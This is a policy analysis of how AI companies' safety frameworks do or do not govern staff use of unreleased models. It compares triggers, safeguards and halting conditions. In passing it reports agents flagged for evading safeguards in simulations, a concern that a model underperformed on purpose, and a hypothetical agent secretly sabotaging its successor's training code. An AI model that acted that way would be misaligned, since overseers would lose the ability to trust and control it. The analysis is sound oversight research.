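A model crosses Amazon's AI R&D threshold when it can replace human researchers and do all the work of creating and deploying new frontier models "that will pose severe risk". Amazon's examples of severe risk are faster development of weapons and hacking methods. Read literally, the threshold would not cover a model that automated all research on harmless successors, although nobody could be sure in advance which successors would be harmless.

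The threshold is about as high as the top level of Microsoft's autonomy scale, and Amazon has no lower level. Amazon's framework would require nothing if a model did nine-tenths of the research and left people to choose among its results.

Suppose Amazon finishes training a model past this threshold in March and plans to launch it in September. Until then, its researchers use the model to design and run experiments for the next one. By September they may already have a successor that is much better at biology or hacking. If the rule applies only at launch, Amazon doesn't need safeguards on the first model until six months after that model began to cause the acceleration that the threshold is about. If Amazon keeps the model in-house, the rule never requires safeguards. METR found no condition for halting development, so no other rule covers this case.

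An earlier deadline would not be enough, because the safeguards do not suit this danger. Amazon's example of an adequate safeguard would stop malicious actors from reliably drawing out the capability, but a researcher who asks the model to do research is not malicious and is using it as intended. Limits on how much the model may do unsupervised would help more, as would a decision by senior managers about how fast to proceed, but Amazon lists neither.

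### Which safeguards affect employees?

Amazon lists its safeguards without separating those for staff from those for customers. The table sorts the main ones by the people they seem designed to stop or protect.

| Safeguard | Designed mainly for | Effect on internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Permission groups and hardware security tokens | Staff | Limits who can reach model systems and data |
| Monitoring for insider threats | Staff | Flags unusual access to code and documents |
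| Encryption of model data | Thieves, inside or outside | Covers temporary copies used in experiments |
| Review of training data, alignment training | All users | Shapes the finished model, but not versions from before the training |
| Filters on prompts and answers | Customers | Depends on how staff reach the model |
| Resistance to malicious fine-tuning | Customers | Slight, since Amazon's developers can retrain the model anyway |
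| Incident response, including fixes for jailbreaks | Customers | Could apply if staff report a problem |

The filters are part of the service that runs the model. Amazon explains in its Hiroshima report that this service screens each prompt before it reaches a Nova model and each answer before it reaches the user. An employee who uses the same service as customers would get the same filters, but a researcher who works directly with the weights would not.

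The security appendix takes up almost three of the framework's eight pages, and most of it is about access. Engineers and data scientists must belong to the right permission group and log in from company-managed devices before they can operate on a model. Amazon keeps these groups as small as it can and audits them regularly. These controls make it harder for an employee to steal a model, but they don't limit the tasks an authorised researcher can give it. The logs that Amazon mentions for its model-development accounts record "security-relevant metadata", such as which machines connected to which. They might show an AI agent contacting an unfamiliar server, but not that it had secretly put a flaw into its successor's training code.

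Two practices in the appendix come closer to governing internal use. One is a two-person rule for all code that engineers add to Amazon's repositories. If this covers code written by a model, a person has to review the model's code before it enters Amazon's software, although the protection depends on how carefully that person reads. The other practice, potentially much broader, requires "all software and AI projects at Amazon" to pass "a full security and safety review" by a central security team. An in-house research agent is surely an AI project, so on its face this requirement applies even if no customer will ever use the agent.

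That sentence is the document's best support for a check on internal use, but it is weak. Amazon does not say whether the review happens before staff start using a system, or whether "safety" includes the dangers behind the three thresholds. The sentence ends a paragraph on security testing, in an appendix that describes Amazon's existing practices. A security team could comply by looking only for software vulnerabilities, without considering how a research agent might affect the pace of AI development.

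### Nova Premier

Amazon first published results under the framework in July 2025, for Nova Premier, then its most capable model. Krishna and colleagues concluded that it was "safe for public release". They did not reach a separate conclusion about use by Amazon's staff, and several of their results would be less reassuring about that use.

In the biological tests, the consultancy Nemesys Insights gave the model 120 sensitive prompts. The model refused 17%, partly deflected another 18% and answered the other 78 directly. Experts had marked 44 of those 78 as ones it should definitely not answer. The direct answers scored 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys judged that the model had an ability "necessary but not sufficient" for crossing the threshold.

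To test cyberattack ability, the team used 40 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Nova Premier knew more about security than its predecessor, Nova Pro, but solved no more challenges. In one, it worked out how to attack a program, but content filters stopped it from writing the final code. The results therefore reflect the filters as well as the model. That is fair for a product that comes with filters, but it is a poor guide to what researchers could do with an unfiltered copy. It also doesn't fit the framework's aim of finding the "outer bounds" of a model's abilities.

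The research tests used RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems. In one, the AI must repair a partly corrupted language model. Nova Premier worked out the damaged model's structure from error messages, then submitted a repair that did not run. METR reviewed transcripts from six tasks and found that every solution either failed or was materially worse than the reference solution. It concluded that Nova Premier had not crossed the AI R&D threshold, and that better prompting or modest fine-tuning was unlikely to change that. This conclusion also holds for internal use, because a model that cannot do the research cannot speed it up inside Amazon.

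A further experiment is more informative about how the model might behave at work. The team ran 100 simulations in which several copies of a model, with access to realistic tools, cooperated or competed on a complex research goal while another AI designed situations to provoke bad behaviour. Other models graded the results for unsafe tool use, attempts to get around safeguards and disregard for the simulation's rules.

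| | Nova Pro | Nova Premier |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with behaviour flagged for review | 17.4% | 32.2% |
| Simulations with at least one flag | 33% | 56% |

Krishna and colleagues reported that none of this behaviour crossed a critical threshold. That is true almost by definition, because Amazon's three thresholds are based on what a model can do, and none covers loss of control. A model could get around safeguards in every simulation and still be below all three. The situations were adversarial, so the rates overstate what would happen in ordinary office work. Still, the more capable model was flagged almost twice as often, and a company would want to examine a result like that before giving agents access to its own systems.

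METR also examined logs from the simulations and saw no signs of sabotage or strategic deception. But it noted that filters had been running and advised Amazon to repeat some tests without them, in case the model had underperformed on purpose.

The paper's abstract calls Nova Premier a "teacher for model distillation". In distillation, developers train a smaller model on the output of a larger one, and any faults in the larger model may pass to the smaller one. A company can do this before it releases the larger model, or without ever releasing it. Amazon's *The 10 most viewed publications of 2025* (2025) explains that customers could use Nova Premier through Bedrock, an AWS service, to create customised variants of smaller Nova models. Amazon may have done the same in-house. Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* lists synthetic generation among the sources of Nova's training data,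 though that does not establish that Nova Premier produced any of it. Amazon's framework does not require an evaluation when one model is used to train another.

### Nova 2.0 Lite

In January 2026, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues published the second evaluation, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework*, which again concluded that the model was safe for public release. They promised reports on later Nova models "as they are made generally available". That promise does not cover models that Amazon keeps for its staff or offers only as a preview.

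Nova 2.0 Lite scored 29% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, on which expert virologists average 22.1%. Nemesys ran a much larger study this time, with nearly 800 participants. It placed the model below the overall weapons threshold but found that the model gave meaningful help with the scientific and technical side of planning a radiological attack. Amazon responded by improving its filters and monitoring.

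With guidance, the model solved 15% of the capture-the-flag challenges, twice the rate of Nova Premier. On RE-Bench, it found by trial and error a valid way to speed up a training program, but it failed to repair the corrupted model. When asked to design and train a small language model, it kept changing the design and never trained the model. The paper gives no results for multi-agent simulations like those that produced many flags in 2025.

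METR again found the model below the AI R&D threshold, relying mainly on results Amazon had supplied. Its statement contains the clearest reference to internal use in either evaluation. Amazon had given METR information that put an upper limit on "the delay from internal use of the model to its public deployment". METR said this made it more confident that the results did not severely underestimate the current risk from automated research.

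The delay between internal use and public release matters because a company that releases models soon after its staff start using them cannot use a much more powerful one in secret for long. If the delay is a year, the model evaluated at launch may already have been used for a year to help build a better one. METR evidently considered the delay relevant to the threshold, and Amazon was willing to answer. But neither published the figure, and the framework does not require Amazon to keep the delay short.

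### Ergo and the 2025 text

Amazon released the weights of a new model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026, and its download page gives the model's size as 598 billion parameters. Publishing weights is public deployment on any reading, so even the narrow wording covers Ergo. But the list of safeguards fits Ergo poorly, because Amazon wrote it for models that it runs itself. Anyone who downloads Ergo can retrain it and run it without Amazon's filters.

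Amazon promotes Ergo for long tasks with little supervision. Engineers can give it a design document and get back a working feature, and in one demonstration it sorted a weekend's worth of customer support email with no human input. If Amazon's own engineers work this way, they are relying on the model in the way that makes internal use risky. It is unclear whether Amazon has published results for Ergo against the three thresholds. The framework commits Amazon to publishing information about safety evaluations when it launches a "frontier" model, but does not define "frontier", so Amazon decides which launches count.

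Amazon promised to revisit the framework at least once a year. It does not appear to have published a new version, though it may have reviewed the old one and left it unchanged. The Nova 2.0 Lite evaluation still used the February 2025 text almost four weeks after California's TFAIA took effect. In September 2026, Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026) reported that Amazon had publicly called for stronger precautions. A revised framework could require Amazon to take them.

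California may require more than Amazon's 2025 text provides. Amazon passes the TFAIA's revenue test, and if it also passes the computing test, it must describe how it handles internal use. A general sentence about security and safety reviews would hardly be enough. Amazon could put the description in a separate document, as OpenAI did, but it is unclear whether it has.

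## NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Naver and Magic

The safety frameworks of NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Naver and Magic do not appear to limit what staff may do with an unreleased model, but some of their provisions apply before release. NVIDIA and Cohere restrict which employees can access a model's weights, and NVIDIA, G42 and Magic provide for halting development. Naver's first framework called for a review every three months, whether or not a launch was due.

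### NVIDIA's risk scores

NVIDIA makes most of its money from chips, but it also releases AI models that anyone can download. *NVIDIA touts Nemotron for specialist business AI uses* (Mitchell, 2026) describes how organisations adapt its open Nemotron models for healthcare, legal work, search and local languages.

*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) sets out NVIDIA's framework, which applies from August 2025. It states that NVIDIA has no frontier models under development. It defines a frontier model as one that exceeds the most advanced models in existence, so a model that only equalled the best would not count. NVIDIA scores its other models by the same method, but its extra precautions for frontier models may never have applied to any model.

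During the design phase, NVIDIA scores each model from 1 to 5 for its intended use, its capabilities and its autonomy, and the highest of the three becomes the overall score. A research agent built for NVIDIA's own engineers would score 1 for use because it has no intended industry. But it would score 5 overall if it had a wide variety of undefined capabilities or acted without a user's approval. NVIDIA would then have to complete a detailed risk assessment and get approval from an independent committee, such as its AI ethics committee. None of these criteria depends on release, so the method could work well for internal use.

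It is less clear that NVIDIA applies its framework to internal use. The framework is about "products", and customers receive all four main types it lists: model files, containers (which bundle a model with the software it needs), web interfaces, and AI built into machines such as robots and cars. NVIDIA also sets no general deadline for the committee's approval, except that if a reassessment raises a model's score, the stricter approval must come before NVIDIA releases the new version. One passage mentions models "deployed at NVIDIA", which could include in-house tools, but it concerns the controls that engineering teams add to their products.

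NVIDIA can lower a model's score by technically restricting the model to the conditions in which NVIDIA tested it. An agent confined to certain coding tasks might drop from 5 to 4, and the leader of the business unit, rather than the committee, could then approve it. For an internal tool, that leader could be the person who wants to use it.

The detailed assessment gives each hazard a score from 1 to 64:

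Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency ranges from 1 to 4 and the other factors from 0.5 to 2. Hazards score higher if they are lasting, sudden, hard to detect or random. For example, an internal agent might secretly put a flaw into the code that trains its successor. If this is very unlikely (1), but the flaw would be permanent, immediate, hidden and random (2 each), the score is 1 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16, a quarter of the maximum. The formula gives extra weight to hidden faults, which are a major worry with internal use. But it has no factor for the amount of harm, so a flaw that made the successor slightly slower could score the same as one that made it dangerous. This omission would also distort comparisons between risks, which are NVIDIA's main use for the scores.

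NVIDIA lists cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and large-scale discrimination as potential hazards of frontier models, but does not list automated AI research or loss of control.

Some provisions do apply while a model is still in-house. If a model shows frontier capabilities before deployment, NVIDIA will "initially" limit access to its weights to "essential personnel". Like Microsoft's limit, this protects the weights but doesn't stop other staff from using the model through internal tools. NVIDIA will also restrict the retraining of frontier models without safeguards in NeMo Customizer, its fine-tuning tool. This restriction might affect employees who use the tool, but it is meant to stop people from teaching a model dangerous tasks or weakening its refusals.

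NVIDIA also mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" but does not specify what would make a pause necessary. Its risk teams can intervene in development timelines and launch decisions. In December 2025, METR counted NVIDIA among the developers with conditions for halting development. It had not done so in March, so NVIDIA may have added this passage in August.

### Cohere's customers and its own staff

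Cohere sells models to businesses and public bodies, some of which run them on their own servers. Cohere (2025) announced its Secure AI Frontier Model Framework on 11 February 2025, and version 1.0 appears to be the latest.

Cohere's framework covers malicious use, such as writing malware, and harmful outputs in ordinary use, such as insecure code or a summary of a CV that leads to discrimination. Cohere chose not to set thresholds for catastrophic abilities, including autonomous research, which is one of the main dangers of internal use. It argued that the evidence on these abilities was immature and said it would concentrate on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". Automated research has since become easier to measure, and SpaceXAI, for example, now tests how well its model does the research tasks of the company's own engineers. Cohere's criterion might therefore now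 include this risk.

Cohere tests models throughout development and runs a comprehensive final evaluation when a model is "nearing launch". Its Chief Scientist then decides whether the model is ready to be "made available to our customers". The "bright line" is that the model must show no significant regressions compared with versions that Cohere has already launched. Because this standard is relative, a model much better at hacking than its predecessor could pass if it did no worse on Cohere's safety tests. The standard applies only at launch, so it doesn't cover earlier use by staff.

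Cohere's only provision on staff access is a security measure. Cohere lists strict access controls against insider and outside threats, and says it restricts internal access to unreleased weights "even more strenuously". As at NVIDIA, this limits who can copy a model but not what employees can do with it.

In its framework, Cohere pays much more attention to its customers' employees than to its own. It suggests that a company giving a model to a large workforce might choose the "strict" safety setting, which blocks profanity, explicit content and violence. It considers malware requests unlikely in businesses because employers usually control how staff use company systems. Cohere may well have similar rules for its own staff, but they are not in the framework. It rates the chance that a customer's developers will introduce insecure code as medium to high. Cohere's own engineers would presumably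 run a similar risk if they used the same model to write code.

Cohere's reliance on its customers' controls has also become less convincing, because it now advertises Command A+, which it calls its most powerful language model, as "available open-source". People outside any business can therefore use the model.

### G42's levels of protection

G42 is an Abu Dhabi group that builds AI largely for its home region. Cabral (2025), in *Abu Dhabi’s G42 launches AI safety framework amid global concern over regulation*, reported the launch of G42's Frontier AI Safety Framework on 6 February 2025. The group developed it with METR and SaferAI, a research organisation that rates companies' risk management.

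G42's framework has thresholds for biological threats and cyberattacks. In an extract that METR reprints, the biological threshold is helping someone with only introductory experience in biology to develop a biological weapon, or helping to design new and more damaging ones. The framework lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as possible additions, and it has no threshold for AI R&D.

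G42 has one four-level scale for deployment safeguards and another for security.

| Level | Deployment safeguards | Security |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards | No significant risk; open-source release possible |
| 2 | Live monitoring, prompt filters, detection of unusual behaviour | Access controls and simulated attacks |
| 3 | Red-teaming, phased rollouts, adversarial testing | Encryption, and access that needs several parties |
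| 4 | "Maximum safety protocols" | Maximum security |

Level 2 monitoring would be useful for overseeing an AI agent working inside the company, because it covers unusual behaviour as well as dangerous questions. But G42 describes the deployment scale as protection against misuse, and its summary of the framework does not mention use by its own staff. The security scale affects employees, since G42 may require several people to approve access to a model, but its stated aims are to prevent theft of weights, data breaches and unauthorised access, not to govern authorised use.

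G42 plans to evaluate models "throughout the model lifecycle", which is broad enough to include models that only staff can use. Of these five developers, only G42 has a framework in which METR found conditions for halting both development and deployment. On paper, this gives G42 more ways to deal with a dangerous in-house model than NVIDIA or Cohere has. But those conditions depend on G42's thresholds for biology and hacking, so a model that automated AI research without being dangerous in either area would not trigger them.

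G42 planned to introduce the framework in stages, with governance and basic security in the first six months and wider monitoring and red-teaming in the next six. It also promised annual transparency reports. These could describe how its staff use models, though G42 does not list that topic among the reports' contents.

### Naver's shift from models to services

Naver is a South Korean internet company whose services include search and shopping. In its first framework, dated 17 June 2024 (Naver, 2024), it aimed to evaluate frontier systems for loss of control every three months, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. It suggested using training compute as an indicator of performance. The schedule suited internal use well because it didn't depend on a launch, so a model that only staff could use would also have been due for review. Microsoft repeats its tests every six months.

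But Naver did not specify what would happen if the review went badly. Its deployment rules were in a separate section on misuse. Under those rules, Naver would withhold a general-purpose system that needed more safeguards, and would limit a lower-risk special-purpose system to "authorized users", who could have been employees or approved customers. If a special-purpose system needed strong safeguards, Naver would not deploy it at all.

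Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (7 July 2026) omits loss of control and the three-monthly review. Naver based its new list of risks on the earlier misuse category alone. The list has three groups to protect (users, members of society and the "AI service ecosystem") and three values (life and physical safety, economic value and freedom from unjust discrimination). Pairing each group with each value gives nine kinds of risk, none of which is specific to research or to a model's behaviour inside the company.

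Naver's safeguards now depend on what a service does and how widely people use it. Naver assesses the impact of high-impact services in a "special domain", meaning a high-risk area under South Korea's AI Basic Act, before launch. For a low-impact service with a narrow use, it sets up suitable safeguards and improves the service after launch. An agent that thirty researchers used to design new models would have a narrow use, and any harm to the public would be indirect. If Naver classified the agent at all, it would probably choose the lowest category, even though the agent could influence Naver's future models far more than a shopping assistant used by millions.

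Naver might not classify such an agent, because its framework is about "AI services". The framework refers to managing the risks of services that Naver "develops and uses", and "uses" could include in-house tools. But Naver also describes the AI it develops and uses as "a daily tool for humanity", which suggests products for the public. In the framework, "internal" models are those that Naver built, as opposed to other companies' models. The teams that apply the framework must do so when developing models as well as when running services, so the text does not exclude unreleased models, though it sets no test or deadline for them.

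Lee (2026), in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*, presents the change as an expansion. Song Dae-seop, who leads Naver's AI safety policy, explained that the company now has to make services safe for tens of millions of people, often by combining several models. The change does expand scrutiny of those services, but it removes the only scheduled check on models that are not part of any service. The new text also drops the old instruction to withhold deployment. Naver decides whether a service meets its safety standards but does not say what happens to one that fails.

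### Magic's coding models

Magic is a startup that builds AI models that write software. It had published its AGI Readiness Policy by March 2025. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work as well as people. In passages that METR reprints, Magic lists cyberattacks, automated AI research, autonomous replication and "potentially" biological weapons as threats. Autonomous replication means a model copies itself across servers and earns money to keep running.

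Of the five developers, only Magic includes automated AI research in its safety framework. This fits its business, since a model that is very good at programming could help write its successor, and Magic's engineers would be the most likely people to use it that way.

Magic nevertheless tied its main testing commitment to deployment, promising to develop detailed tests for dangerous capabilities "prior to deploying frontier coding models". If "deploying" means giving customers access, this leaves the same gap as Amazon's launch deadline, and the tests might not exist while engineers were using the model. But the research threat comes largely from a developer's own use, so one could reasonably argue that Magic must have meant "deploying" to include internal use.

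The halting conditions that METR found in Magic's policy cover only development, which makes them more useful than Amazon's for governing internal use. Engineers might still be able to use the existing model during a halt, as under Microsoft's pause pledge. But at a company that makes coding models, using a model to write training code is arguably development, so a halt could cover the most important internal use.

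Magic relies heavily on benchmark scores to assess its models. A company can run benchmarks on an unreleased model, so a score can trigger action long before launch. But METR found no commitment by Magic to draw out a model's full abilities during tests. A model might therefore score below a threshold even though it could perform better with improved tools or instructions.

### Signatories without a framework

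*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's list from December 2025, lists six signatories of the Seoul commitments that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of two other signatories, IBM had published a summary of its existing AI governance but no framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. Some of these companies may have published more since.

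AGORA lists IBM, Samsung, Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu among the sixteen original signatories. 01.AI and MiniMax joined later, as evidently did Magic and NVIDIA.

These six companies have published no framework, so readers have no text from which to work out what they mean by "deployment", as they do with Amazon and Microsoft. Readers have only the companies' Seoul promise to develop and deploy AI responsibly. The companies' silence on internal use is also less revealing than it would be if they had written detailed rules for release, because that would show they had treated the two differently.

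Some of these companies make very capable models. In October 2026, Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter model. It scored 48% on an index of coding agents, roughly level with Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on that index. Both companies are on METR's list, and coding is among the most useful skills for automating AI research.

In its announcement, Mistral supports its safety claims by reporting that the model refused 96.6% of malicious requests about hacking. Like xAI's refusal test, this figure does not measure how the model might behave while Mistral's engineers use it as an agent. Mistral does not appear to have published a framework under the EU Code or the TFAIA that deals with internal use.

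METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a public-domain template for companies that want to write a framework. It draws mainly on the EU Code. A November 2025 revision extended it to cover "using" models and added internal use risk reports, the name Meta later gave its own reports to authorities.

### Trigger words compared

Quotation marks in the table show the developers' exact words. The last column gives the effect of the provision closest to internal use.

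| Developer and date | What triggers a test or decision | Closest provision to internal use | What that provision governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, August 2025 | Testing "before public deployment" | Weights limited to "essential personnel"; power to "pause development" | Security of weights; development |
| Cohere, February 2025 | "nearing launch"; "made available to our customers" | "internal access to unreleased model weights" is restricted | Security of weights |
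| G42, February 2025 | Evaluations "throughout the model lifecycle" | Conditions for halting development | Development |
| Naver, June 2024 | "Every 3 months, or when performance increases by 6x" | The same review, which did not depend on launch | Assessment only |
| Naver, July 2026 | "pre-launch impact assessment" for high-risk services | Services that Naver "develops and uses" | Unclear; no specific duty |
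| Magic, by March 2025 | "prior to deploying frontier coding models" | Conditions for halting development | Development, perhaps including coding work by the model |

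## Does silence mean exemption or implied coverage?

Phrases such as "made available to our customers" refer to people outside the company, but "deployment" and "development" could also cover use by its own staff. If a company uses those general words and never mentions internal use, it may have promised nothing about internal use (the exemption reading), or its general promises may already apply there (the implied-coverage reading). The choice matters most for Microsoft, Amazon and xAI's June 2026 text. Meta defines internal deployment, so the only question for Meta is which of its rules apply to internal deployment.

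### Arguments for exemption

Some companies limit their promises with the word "public" or "publicly". Amazon promises that a dangerous model "will not be publicly deployed" without safeguards, which may leave it free to use the model internally without them before launch. But Amazon may also have specified public deployment because it worries readers most, without meaning to exempt internal use. Its framework makes the same promise elsewhere without "publicly", which weakens the case for an exemption.

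Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all included rules on internal use in their frameworks, which shows that a company can easily write one if it wants to. Whether this suggests that other companies left the subject out deliberately depends on when they published. Amazon, Cohere and G42 published their frameworks in February 2025, following the Seoul commitments, which don't discuss staff use, so they may not have thought of it (although xAI's draft from the same month did mention it). Microsoft revised its framework a year later and cited three laws that cover a developer's own use as the reason, so it is much harder to believe that it overlooked the subject. Still, Microsoft may have left it out because it thought other policies covered it, or because it didn't want to make a promise that a regulator could enforce.

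The TFAIA also distinguishes use from deployment, and someone drafting a framework with the Act at hand would probably do the same. This can't explain Amazon's wording, which is more than seven months older than the Act. For newer texts, supporters of implied coverage can reply that the Act requires large developers to describe how they manage internal use, and that readers should interpret a developer's general words broadly because they normally assume the author obeyed the law. But the broad reading would not make the company compliant, because the word "deployment" alone doesn't describe how the company manages internal use, even if it includes use by staff.

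Another argument for reading "deployment" as excluding staff use is that the safeguards companies promise for it are designed for customers. Refusals, account bans and staged release make little sense for staff, and a company's own experts need versions of the model that don't refuse.

That is partly wrong as a matter of fact. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked companies in 2025 which safeguards they required for broad internal deployment. Zhipu selected five:

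- protections against misuse while the model is running
- time-limited access to versions without refusals, for staff who apply with a research need
- logs of all inputs and outputs, kept for at least 30 days
- analysis of all internal interactions for abnormal activity
- live monitoring, with automatic editing of suspicious outputs

Several of these measures closely resemble what companies do for customers. A list of safeguards aimed at outsiders therefore shows whom the company had in mind, but not that the safeguards couldn't apply to employees.

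### Arguments for implied coverage

In ordinary engineering language, deploying software means putting it into operation for its users, so a firm that installs a payroll system for its own accountants has deployed it. Microsoft calls its engineers' use of GitHub Copilot an "internal deployment". xAI's June 2026 text opens by listing "development, deployment, and release" separately, which suggests that deployment includes something other than release.

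But people add "internal" because readers usually associate "deployment" alone with customers. Lists like xAI's also often contain words that overlap. In December 2025, xAI used the same three words in a text that dealt with internal use in a separate sentence, as if "deployment" did not already cover it. Ordinary usage shows that "deployment" can include use by staff, but not that it does so in a particular promise.

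Companies also test their models during training, long before any customer has access. This could mean they believe danger can begin before launch, since otherwise one round of tests shortly before launch would be enough. But they may also test early for commercial reasons, because faults are cheaper to fix in a half-finished model and a company wants to know early whether it will be able to sell the result. Testing also does not restrict anything by itself.

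Promises to pause development are better evidence. Microsoft has made one, and METR found that NVIDIA, G42 and Magic set conditions for halting development. Since customers don't have a model while it is in development, these companies seem to accept that a model can be too dangerous before release. It would be strange to stop training for that reason but let thousands of employees keep using the latest version. But a company might pause for other reasons, such as the risk that someone will steal the weights, or because it sees no point in finishing a model it could never release. Microsoft's pledge also applies only to risks it cannot sufficiently mitigate. So a reader could fairly infer that Microsoft would withdraw a model from staff in an extreme case, but not that every deployment rule applies to internal use.

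Company-wide programmes add little to the case for implied coverage. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard and Amazon's security and safety review of all AI projects suggest that both companies place some controls on staff use. But a rule in one policy does not become part of another by implication, and a framework may omit internal use because another policy already addresses it. The TFAIA penalises a large developer for breaking its published framework, which includes an internal handbook only if the company incorporates it.

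### Rules of interpretation

Lawyers have rules for texts like these, and two of them pull in opposite directions here.

The restaurant sign illustrates the rule that naming one thing may exclude others (*expressio unius*). The rule is most reliable when the author has evidently considered the whole subject and chosen what to include. Applied to Amazon's phrase "publicly deployed", it favours reading internal use as exempt.

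In contract law, unclear wording may count against its author (*contra proferentem*). If an insurance policy covers "flood" and it is unclear whether a burst pipe counts, a court may decide for the customer, because the insurer chose the word and could have chosen a clearer one. Applied to "deployment", this rule favours reading the word to include internal use.

Neither reading fits a voluntary safety policy well. A legislature or a careful contract drafter uses the same word for the same thing throughout, but safety frameworks are partly technical plans and partly public relations, and several teams may have written them. Amazon describes the trigger for its main rule in several ways within a few pages, so a difference in wording may have no meaning.

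The rule that unclear text should be read against its author presupposes another party who relied on the text. Nobody signed Amazon's framework or gave Amazon anything in return for it, and Amazon can revise it. Even for contracts, California's Civil Code applies this rule only to uncertainty that its other rules of interpretation do not resolve.

Interpretation matters in practice because, under the TFAIA, a court might have to decide whether a large developer broke its own framework. Reading unclear words against the company would discourage vagueness, but courts are reluctant to penalise anyone who had no fair warning of what the rules required. If the company's narrow reading is reasonable, the concern about fair warning would probably prevail. The Act also separately bans misleading statements, which depends on what a reader would reasonably have believed. A company that encouraged the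 public to think its safeguards covered use by its staff could breach that ban even if the narrow reading of its framework is correct.

### When the text settles nothing

A third possibility is that the wording leaves the question open. In that case, the company has neither agreed to cover internal use nor claimed an exemption for it, and its framework contains no commitment on internal use that an outsider can check.

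In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that vague commitments in safety frameworks make it difficult to predict a company's decisions, assess whether its planned responses are adequate, or tell whether it has kept its word. Microsoft's silence on internal use causes all three problems. Nobody can predict from its framework whether researchers would keep access to a model rated high for autonomy, and if they did, nobody could prove that Microsoft had broken a promise.

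Whether silence exempts internal use or leaves the question open affects what a company can claim. Under the exemption reading, Microsoft could let staff use a dangerous model and truthfully say that it had followed its framework. If the framework leaves the question open, following it is no evidence that internal use was safe. The omission is also no evidence that the company is careless. Zhipu has no published framework, yet it reported more safeguards for internal use than many companies with frameworks have written down.

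In enforcement, reading the text as unsettled lets the developer benefit from vagueness. A regulator has to prove a breach, and it would lose against a text that settles nothing, just as it would under the exemption reading. That is a good reason for outsiders to give no credit for general words, but a weaker objection to describing the text as unsettled. Even a promise that mentions "internal use" may not be checkable, as xAI's undefined "extensive rollout" showed, because outsiders also need a date, a number or a published result.

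The answer differs between texts. Amazon's main safeguard rule is better read as exempting internal use, because Amazon's safety team treats release and deployment as one step. xAI's condition on "use" probably covers use by staff, though xAI has given outsiders no way to check it. Microsoft's text is the clearest example of one that leaves the question open, since the company's everyday vocabulary suggests coverage but most of its safeguards suggest exemption.

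### A model that staff use for four months

Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March and gives it to 2,000 staff on 1 April. On 15 April its evaluators find that the model has crossed an AI R&D threshold. The company launches it on 1 August.

This analysis assumes that the model is within each framework's scope and gets the lowest rating that triggers safeguards, which is "high" at Meta and Microsoft. "Action" means safeguards against the danger or limits on use, because tests and reports alone don't change the staff's work. A date is clear if even someone who reads silence as exemption would accept it.

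| Text | Clear date for action | Date on the most generous reading | What the generous date depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, April 2026 | 1 August (15 April if "critical") | 1 April | The main threshold table applies to internal deployment |
| xAI, June 2026 | 1 August, if xAI finds the risk unacceptable | Before 1 March | xAI must properly assess the risk before it proceeds with development or use |
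| Microsoft, February 2026 | 1 August | 1 April | "Deployment" includes use by staff |
| Amazon, February 2025 | 1 August | 1 April | "Deploy" includes use by staff |

Going by the clear dates, 2,000 people use the model without the required safeguards for 122 days, and for 108 of those days the company knows what the model can do. If the company cancels the launch, the August date no longer applies and the staff can keep using the model without those safeguards indefinitely.

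Some of the generous dates are more plausible than others. For loss of control, Meta's generous date is also the better reading, because Meta counts internal deployment as deployment. Amazon's April date is the least plausible. A middle reading relies on Amazon's promise to add safeguards "upon determining" that a model has crossed a threshold. That would give a date of 15 April without any argument over "deploy", but Amazon's only deadline for finishing the safeguards is deployment.

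If Meta rates the model critical, its clear deadline for completing the risk assessment and validating safeguards comes earlier, before any further development of the model. One reason for giving that rating is that continued development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario. A model that automates research might well contribute to Meta's scenario of development outpacing safety tests. A strict reader could still object that this pauses development of the model but not its use.

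xAI has the widest gap between the two dates. Because its condition of acceptable risk covers development as well as use, a generous reader could demand that judgement while the model was still in training. But xAI has no AI R&D threshold, so the discovery of 15 April has no fixed consequence, and the only firm deadline is public release.

Some lesser duties apply earlier. Amazon's evaluators must report the result to senior executives after 15 April, and Microsoft would restrict access to the model's weights. xAI's December 2025 text, which may still apply in California, would have required a review of catastrophic risks before 1 April, since a rollout to 2,000 employees is extensive by almost any standard. That is the earliest clear date in any of these texts for a step prompted by staff use, although xAI promised only a review.

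### How outside assessors score silence

Assessors usually give companies no credit for what a framework might imply. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They supported each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasoning, so a company is unlikely to score well for a duty its framework never states.

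The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched its best peer on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores do not simply reflect an impossible standard. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The study also criticises the phrases "as appropriate" and "may consider", which leave a decision to the company even when its framework covers the subject.

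These figures don't measure silence on internal use. The criteria fall under risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance, with no separate category for internal use. A framework could do fairly well on all of them while covering only released models. The study also measures whether a company has written a commitment down, and it acknowledges that documents may not reflect practice.

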